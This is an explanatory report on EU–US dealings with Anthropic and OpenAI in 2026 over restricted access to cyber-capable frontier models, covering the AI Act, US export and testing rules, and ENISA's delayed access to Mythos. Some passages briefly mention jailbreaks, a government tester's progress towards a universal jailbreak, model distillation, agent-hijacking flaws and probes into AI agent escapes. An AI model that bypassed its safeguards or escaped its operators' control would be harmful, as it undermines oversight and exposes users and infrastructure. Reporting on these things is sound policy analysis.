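# How the European Union and the United States deal with frontier AI developers over restricted access to their models

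## What it means to restrict access to a frontier model, and who can do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, able to write, program and reason across many fields. Developers usually sell access to these models to anyone who will pay. In April 2026 Anthropic, a developer in California, announced a model that it would not sell to the public, and let a few dozen organisations use it instead. Later that year OpenAI also held back its strongest models for a time. The US government intervened twice in June to limit who could use new models, and the European Union spent months trying to obtain one that American companies and agencies already had.

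Everyone involved gave computer security as the reason. Most software contains mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take it over. Finding one and writing an exploit, the working attack that uses it, took a skill that few people have. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, Anthropic said that its new model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to break into, for 27 years. OpenBSD's maintainers used the finding to repair their code, but a criminal who got it first could have used it to crash firewalls. Defenders and attackers find flaws in the same way, so an AI developer cannot easily remove a model's harmful skill and leave the useful one.

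By June the organisations using the model had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) identified checking and patching them as the new bottleneck. Holding a model back gives the people who patch flaws a head start. Anthropic sells the model, so its figures warrant some caution, but OpenAI has made a similar claim. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, states that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

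### The public bodies

The main actor on the European side is the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. Its AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), a separate body, supports member states on computer security but does not supervise AI developers.

The White House dealt with developers directly, partly through its Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Commerce Department can both test a developer's model and forbid its export, through two separate bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, the rules under which a company may need a licence to send goods, software or technology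 abroad.

### Three kinds of access

Officials and journalists used the one word "access" for at least three different arrangements in 2026.

User access is permission for customers to use a model, usually by sending it prompts over the internet. Anthropic gave customers this access to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, when it put the model on general sale. The public version came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. If a customer's question touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like part of an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the classifiers would also flag some harmless requests.

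With defender access, a developer gives selected organisations a model early, or in a fuller version, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The best-known case is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview. Anthropic began with eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. OpenAI runs a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a limited preview of a specialised model for defenders, which began on 7 May.

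Regulator access lets a public authority test a model or check the developer's claims about it. For example, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that on 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, a center within the standards institute, evaluate their models before release. The developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Examiners who test only the safeguarded version learn how well the safeguards work, but little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

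A body can have one of these kinds of access without the others. On 21 April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the main civilian agency that helps protect US banks, power plants and other infrastructure from cyberattack, had no access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had only briefed it on the model's capabilities. CAISI was reportedly testing the model at that point, and the National Security Agency was using it. OpenAI's paying customers can use GPT-6 Astra, but Fortune (2026) reported that their version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks.

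ENISA's position is harder to classify. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency would join Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders. When the Commission confirmed in September that ENISA was testing a Mythos model, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presented this as an early example of the AI Act at work, but also described the arrangement as voluntary. "Voluntary" seems the better description, since Anthropic decides who joins Glasswing. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* pointed out that the agency did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission would say which safeguards were active in the version under test. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial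 Intelligence* (2026) makes separate commitments to build up the EU's capacity to evaluate frontier models before release and to help European organisations obtain advanced cyber capabilities.

### The models in dispute

Most of the disputes of 2026 concerned five releases. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was starting with a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the US government. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) gave 9 July as the release date for everyone else. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages, beginning with members of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

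| Model | Developer | Launch | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | Glasswing partners only |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | The general public, with safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Glasswing partners, without the cybersecurity safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 26 June 2026 | A small group of trusted partners |
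| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | Daybreak organisations, then paying customers; strongest cyber functions for trusted testers only |

Anthropic still offers both a public and a restricted version of its model. By November these were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, respectively. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through vetting programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

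### Servers and weights

How much a developer can restrict access to a model, and whether it can change that decision later, depends on where the model runs. A model is a file of weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of the models in the table to themselves and sell a service in which customers send prompts to a server and get answers back. Even the most trusted customers get access this way. Glasswing partners reached Mythos Preview through Anthropic's programming interface or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

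Every exchange therefore passes through the provider. Anthropic can send a risky question to a weaker model, and it keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI can pause an answer halfway while a larger model reviews the conversation, and then withhold the answer. The provider can also withdraw a model. Anthropic did this for every customer on 12 June after a US order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

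Nobody can restrict access to a model once someone else has a copy of its weights. The holder can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and keep running the model, whatever the developer or a government later decides. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, drew this lesson from attempts to enforce rules against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose weights anyone can download. A duty to appoint a legal representative in Europe achieved little once copies were circulating.

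Restrictions on a model offered only through a server can also be circumvented. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak against Fable 5 in a brief round of testing, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule them out completely. Competitors can also "distil" a model by training their own on large numbers of its answers.

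Other companies can also catch up with a restricted model. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many would have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months. Just over three weeks later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much output. OpenAI ran this single benchmark itself, and said that Sol had not built a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers on its own. Still, the result suggests that other companies can match a restricted model within months, perhaps only a few.

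### Who can impose a restriction

Three parties can restrict a customer's access to a model: the company that made it, the government of the country it comes from, and the government of the country where the customer wants to use it.

The developer can restrict access to a model most easily, because it can decline to sell it. Anthropic chose on its own to do this with Mythos Preview. Developers can have mixed motives. OpenAI gave security reasons for the staged release of Astra, but a spokesperson also told Fortune that a limited start would let the company add computing capacity for "a very large model".

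The state from which a model is supplied can order restrictions, as the US government did on 12 June, or request them. Later that month, the two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time that the US government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company described its situation as voluntary. That word probably overstates how free OpenAI was to refuse, because news of the request came thirteen days after the order against Anthropic, and OpenAI had just seen what the government could do without asking. The company also wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

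The state where a model is used controls its own market. In the EU, the Commission can investigate developers under the AI Act and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. These powers are suited to keeping a product out or making it safer, but in the spring of 2026 the EU wanted a model that its developer was not offering to it.

A European bank can get access to Mythos 5 only if Anthropic accepts it as a partner and neither the US government nor European law blocks the supply.

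### Why Washington has more leverage than Brussels

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so the US government can issue orders to them under its own law. The EU has no comparable developer. Schaefer (2026) wrote in May, in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, that European firms such as Mistral AI of France lagged far behind in developing models and in capital for data centres.

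The White House asked OpenAI for a limited launch and got one, but the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May and still did not have Mythos. Anthropic made ENISA an offer, but on 1 July the Commission said it had not led to effective access following the US export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). CEPS compared the EU to someone standing in a queue that Washington can close overnight. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* of "managed interdependence", in which the two sides bargain case by case and one has most of the leverage.

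A developer's location only partly explains who gets access. OpenAI, which is American like Anthropic, was already planning in May to give the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*). ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Britain has no more legal power over Anthropic's head office than the EU has, but its AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, attributed this to reputation, because the British institute had a proven record as a tester and the AI Office was still "an unknown quantity". If he is right, the EU could gain some of the access it lacks by building up its own expertise, even with the developers based elsewhere.

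The EU also has some leverage, since developers want its customers. A Commission spokesperson said in May that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, it would ensure access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. Europe is also home to firms that the AI industry depends on, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for producing advanced chips, though the Atlantic Council argues that member states would need a more unified policy to use them as leverage. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* noted in December that formal proceedings against American developers could raise tensions with President Donald Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms.

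## Rules and cooperation before April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the EU had a detailed law on frontier models that the Commission could not yet enforce. The United States had hardly any federal rules on them, but government testers had been examining the leading models for more than a year. The positions were nearly reversed in late 2023, when the United States had just imposed binding duties on developers and the EU was still negotiating its law.

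### The American reporting duties

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind companies only under an existing statute. This one used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", which roughly meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety (Federal Register, 2023).

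A company had to report its training plans and how it protected them from intruders. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it secured them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. Until NIST, the federal standards institute, wrote guidance on such tests, the company had to include the results of any it had run on a few named dangers. These included whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain and whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them, the capability that made Mythos Preview controversial two and a half years later.

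The order covered models based on the amount of computation used to train them. This amount, measured in arithmetic operations, gives a rough idea of a model's capability before anyone has tested it. The provisional threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

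The order addressed foreigners only as developers of models. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. It did not restrict foreigners from using American models, and it gave no agency the power to delay a model's release.

BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule by 20 January 2025. President Donald Trump revoked the order that day, the first of his second term, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. The duties had lasted less than fifteen months. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law to replace them, and in December 2025 Trump signed another order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

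### Testing by agreement

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST after the 2023 order, lasted longer. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

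These agreements rested on the companies' consent, so they could remain in force after the order ended. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, renamed the institute CAISI and changed much of its purpose. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for what the statement called demonstrable risks, such as those from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. But the department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The EU's AI Office had regarded the institute as its technical partner, but the center now had instructions to resist the sort of law that the AI Office exists to apply.

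Testing continued, and in September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that both companies had made security improvements after evaluations by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI, CAISI's staff had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

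According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit its new instructions. Testers from across the government could now take part, and the work could happen in classified facilities. NIST gave the number of evaluations but not the findings, so it is hard for outsiders to judge the quality of the work. Its announcements did not mention any power to stop a release if a model did badly.

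### The export rule for model weights

A week before Biden left office, his administration also tried to restrict exports of AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly concerned advanced chips, but it would also have created the first US export controls on model weights, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

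The weights rule applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Anyone sending such weights to most countries would have needed permission from BIS. The rule exempted companies with headquarters in the United States or in certain allied countries, unless the destination was under an arms embargo. It did not cover models with published weights, or any closed model less capable than the best published one. To limit evasion, it also covered certain weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

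The rule's control on model weights would have done little to settle the later disputes over Mythos. A Polish bank using the model through Anthropic's servers would not have received the weights, so the control would not have applied to it. American developers could also have kept copies of their weights in European data centres under the exemption. The rule was better suited to preventing a rival state from obtaining a whole model than to deciding which customers could use one.

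Europeans objected to the rule mainly because it treated EU members differently. Ten of the 27 were on the list of favoured allies, while the others, including Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states, would have faced stricter licensing for chips. According to the Atlantic Council, EU leaders feared that this would undermine the single market, in which goods and services are supposed to move freely between member states.

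The rule never took effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement officers not to enforce it, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The bureau said that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. It promised to formalize the withdrawal through a regulation and to issue a replacement later.

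### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The EU's rules were taking effect while Washington was withdrawing its own. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. Mythos Preview launched during that twelve-month gap.

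Articles 53 and 54 of the AI Act apply to general-purpose models of every size. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers that publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless their model is classed as posing systemic risk.

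That category is general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 limits it to models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the American threshold, so the AI Act covers models that Biden's order would not have covered. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the EU threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

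Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model while it is still in training. The provider may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

Article 55 then adds four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
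- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU.
- It must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible remedies.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

These articles demand more than Biden's order, which made companies report the tests they had run. The AI Act obliges companies to test their models and reduce the risks they find. It does not require the Commission's approval before a release, or oblige a company to offer a model in Europe or give European defenders access to one. The duties apply only to companies that place a model on the EU market.

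The German Marshall Fund (2024) noted that the American order treated national security as central, whereas the AI Act exempts it and leaves it to the member states. The AI Office may ask whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, because that is a systemic risk, but the intelligence services that know most about such attacks answer to national governments. CAISI could bring in colleagues from across the federal government to test a model, while the AI Office had no comparable group.

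### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 leaves many details open, such as what counts as "without undue delay". The EU filled them in with a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies can choose to sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the law. Those that don't sign have to show the AI Office that they comply by other means.

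The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. That chapter names four dangers that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time it places the model on the market, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

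The chapter also calls for outside evaluators, except for models that are no riskier than one already assessed and for companies that looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It sets deadlines for a company's first report on a serious incident: two days if the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

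About two dozen companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the AI Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show in some other way that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The big Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not signed either.

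The two companies at the centre of the 2026 disputes had both accepted the whole Code. They had promised to explain their models' risks to the AI Office, but ordinarily they only had to provide documents. A report on a model is much less useful than the model itself for finding weaknesses in a bank's software. Anthropic could therefore comply fully with the Code without giving European defenders access to Mythos.

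### What the two sides did together

The EU and the United States cooperated mainly through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which they created in June 2021 for regular meetings between American cabinet members and European commissioners. In December 2022 the council produced a Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management, in which the two sides promised common terms, cooperation on technical standards, and shared methods for tracking AI risks.

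The most tangible result was a glossary of 65 terms with agreed definitions, which experts from both sides published in May 2023 and revised in April 2024. Shared definitions are useful because regulators who mean different things by "risk" cannot easily compare their findings. But the definitions were not binding, and the roadmap did not lead to a common test that a developer could pass once for both sides.

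The TTC held its last ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. There the two sides announced a dialogue between the new AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute on tools and benchmarks for evaluating models. That July, the two bodies held a technical discussion on labelling AI-generated content, public computing infrastructure and beneficial uses of AI such as weather modelling. The announced topics did not include the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. The TTC held no ministerial meetings after Trump returned to office, and in April 2026 the Atlantic Council judged that the TTC was unlikely to return in its earlier form.

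A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, lasted longer. Ten members, including the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. They agreed on a statement about how to assess the risks of advanced AI, announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, and ran a joint test to see whether different institutes would get comparable results from the same model. An exercise in 2025 examined AI agents, including their cybersecurity skills.

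The institutes used Llama 3.1 405B for the first test. Meta had published the model's weights for anyone to download, which made it suitable for checking methods but meant that nobody had to ask a developer for access or decide which governments should have it. In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They dropped the word "safety", as the American institute had done six months before, but continued the technical work.

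The joint trade statement of 21 August 2025 was part of a bargain over tariffs. In it, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", and the United States would try to make the chip exports easier once those requirements were in place. The statement did not address the testing of frontier models or who could use them.

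### Why cooperation was weak by spring 2026

Antonio Calcara's brief for the Atlantic Council appeared on 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He blames poor cooperation on unpredictable American policy, disagreement among EU members about China, and Washington's habit of giving little weight to its allies' interests. He adds that coordination was also limited under Biden.

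The charge of unpredictability is the best supported. Calcara's evidence comes from chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and within months it reversed the decision, reportedly in return for 15% of the sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25%. US policy on models looks similarly unpredictable. Within five months of Trump's return, the United States had dropped its reporting duties, abandoned an export rule two days before companies had to comply, and given its testing institute a new purpose. A European official who had planned around any of these in 2024 would have had to start again. The testing agreements are the exception, probably in part because they suited the companies as well as the government.

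Disagreement among EU member states over China matters much less for frontier models than for export controls on chipmaking machines, where the Dutch, German and other governments each have something to lose. It is hard to find a case where it delayed work on frontier models. The member states had agreed on the AI Act, which sets the same duties for model providers across the EU.

The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule supports Calcara's claim that Washington neglected its allies, but American cooperation with Britain is harder to reconcile with his argument. American testers worked with the British institute on unreleased or commercially sensitive systems under both Biden and Trump, so Washington was capable of close cooperation with a European ally. One explanation, which Harry Law put forward, is the British institute's proven record. Another is that Britain had no law like the AI Act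 for CAISI to resist. The evidence fits both explanations, but they suggest different remedies. The EU can hire more testers, but it is unlikely to repeal its law to please Washington.

Calcara writes mostly about chips and export controls, which may be why he says little about how badly EU and US institutions matched. His example of successful cooperation is the export controls on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when the two sides drew up a common list of goods to withhold. Both had authorities that could license or refuse exports, and they agreed on the target. For frontier models, by 2025, the EU's AI Office had a law to enforce but little experience of testing, while CAISI in the United States had experienced testers but no law to apply. Even with goodwill, it would not have been obvious what the two bodies should do for each other.

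Marzia Giambertoni of RAND, an American research institute, judges the existing arrangements somewhat more favourably. In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (2026), she finds that they support dialogue and joint research reasonably well, but that governments underuse them and that they have never produced a lasting strategic partnership. She recommends making the two sides' evaluations, tests and standards compatible now, because this should be useful however AI develops. Her recommendation fits the history of the glossary and the joint tests, which were modest but survived better than anything more ambitious.

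Calcara proposes a small, informal EU–US group to share information on export controls and coordinate their enforcement. No similar EU–US arrangement covered frontier models in April 2026. The TTC had stopped meeting, the network of institutes compared methods, and the trade statement dealt with chips. The Commission had no joint procedure with the United States for requesting a model that an American company was withholding, and it made its request to Anthropic.

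## Europe's request for access to Claude Mythos, April to early June 2026

When the Commission began asking Anthropic about Mythos Preview in April 2026, some American companies had already been using the model for weeks. Anthropic's launch partners for Project Glasswing were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic did not name the 40 or so other organisations in the programme. Agence France-Presse reported that all of them came from the United States, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*.

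### Why Anthropic kept the programme small

Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and it wanted the owners of the most widely used software to fix it first. FFmpeg, which many other products use to handle video, had contained a flaw for 16 years. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

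Partners were to search their own code for flaws, examine finished programs without the source code, and stage trial attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale. It hoped to offer other models of the same class widely once it could reliably block dangerous answers. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5, which avoided this problem by passing cybersecurity questions to an older model.

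Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and the law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, expected sceptics to suspect a publicity stunt. But the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found a real advance. In its simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to finish all 32. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. These results support a cautious release more than talk of imminent catastrophe. By 1 June, *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (Foo, 2026) was describing the early fears as apparently overstated.

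### The first meetings

The British institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Authorities in the EU had only descriptions of the model to work from. POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The BSI had not been able to test the model, as The Decoder relayed.

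The Commission's AI Office had held regular technical meetings with Anthropic since August 2025, because the company had signed the Code of Practice, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Commission officials met Anthropic about Mythos on 15 April, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said afterwards that they had received "certain information". By early May, Anthropic had also briefed them on the model's cyber capabilities and on Glasswing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

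Finance ministers wanted more than briefings. On 4 May, after a meeting of the Eurogroup (the euro countries' finance ministers), Economy Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said the talks had also covered access to "cyber-resilience" tests for European companies, particularly banks (Denuit, in *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*). Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, called the same day for a European response that would secure access. That month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, asking for ENISA to get the model, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. The EU was now asking for its officials to be able to examine the model and for its banks to have defender access, and getting one would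 not guarantee the other.

Parliament's internal market committee invited Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, to a hearing on 6 May. The company declined, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice. The refusal was poorly received, and Anthropic later sent someone else to appear before the committee. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, told POLITICO that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe" (IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

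The officials who attended on 6 May were calmer than the politicians. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not led to access and warned that other models would soon have similar abilities, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the committee that companies were already successfully fixing their software with weaker models. Despina Spanou, from the Commission's digital department, wanted member states to implement existing cybersecurity laws. Six of the 27 had still not passed national rules under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive.

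### OpenAI's offer

In the week of 11 May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The offer covered the AI Office, businesses and governments, and included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who leads the company's work with governments, wrote to the Commission and said that OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. He told Schaefer that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

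OpenAI had a commercial interest in looking more helpful than its rival, but it offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber before the AI Office had any power to demand a model. With GPT-5.5-Cyber, the Commission could study this kind of risk and help organisations look for flaws, but it could not check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Regnier welcomed the offer and said that the talks with the two companies were at different stages. He said Anthropic and the Commission had met "four or five" times.

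### San Francisco and the offer to ENISA

Commission officials arranged to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about Mythos and request access. The Star's *EU girds for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* cited a person familiar with the plans, who said any final decision would probably need the US government's approval. The two governments had not set a date to discuss it. The article did not identify a law that required this approval, but the White House had recently rejected, on security grounds, Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more companies and organisations.

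Anthropic had reason to take such an objection seriously, whatever its legal force, because it had already clashed with the US government by resisting some military uses of its models. Another person told Bloomberg that the company was working urgently to expand access in Europe. If both accounts are right, the main obstacle by late May was the US government, even though European politicians were directing most of their anger at Anthropic.

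Anthropic formally invited the EU to access Mythos after the San Francisco meeting, according to a POLITICO report reposted in *Anthropic Invites EU To Access Mythos* (BeauHD, 2026). Anthropic would admit ENISA to Project Glasswing. On 1 June the Commission welcomed "the latest developments on potential future access", but an ENISA source stressed that nothing was confirmed yet (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

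The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA could use the model securely. One open point was how far Anthropic's access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. This worry was reasonable because Anthropic runs the model as a service, so an agency that uses it to look for weaknesses in its own networks has to send the company details of those networks. Anthropic needed to know that nobody could reach Mythos through a poorly protected ENISA account.

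On 2 June, one day after the ENISA news, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to Glasswing. The Financial Times listed their countries, and seven were EU members: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden (TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*). Anthropic did not name the organisations, which still had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic said the expansion followed weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others, which suggests that the White House had dropped or narrowed its objection.

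### What ENISA received, and when

The offer soon stalled. On 12 June Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, under a US order, and ENISA still had no access on 1 July. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the delay was due to both the US restrictions and months of wrangling over the type and scope of access.

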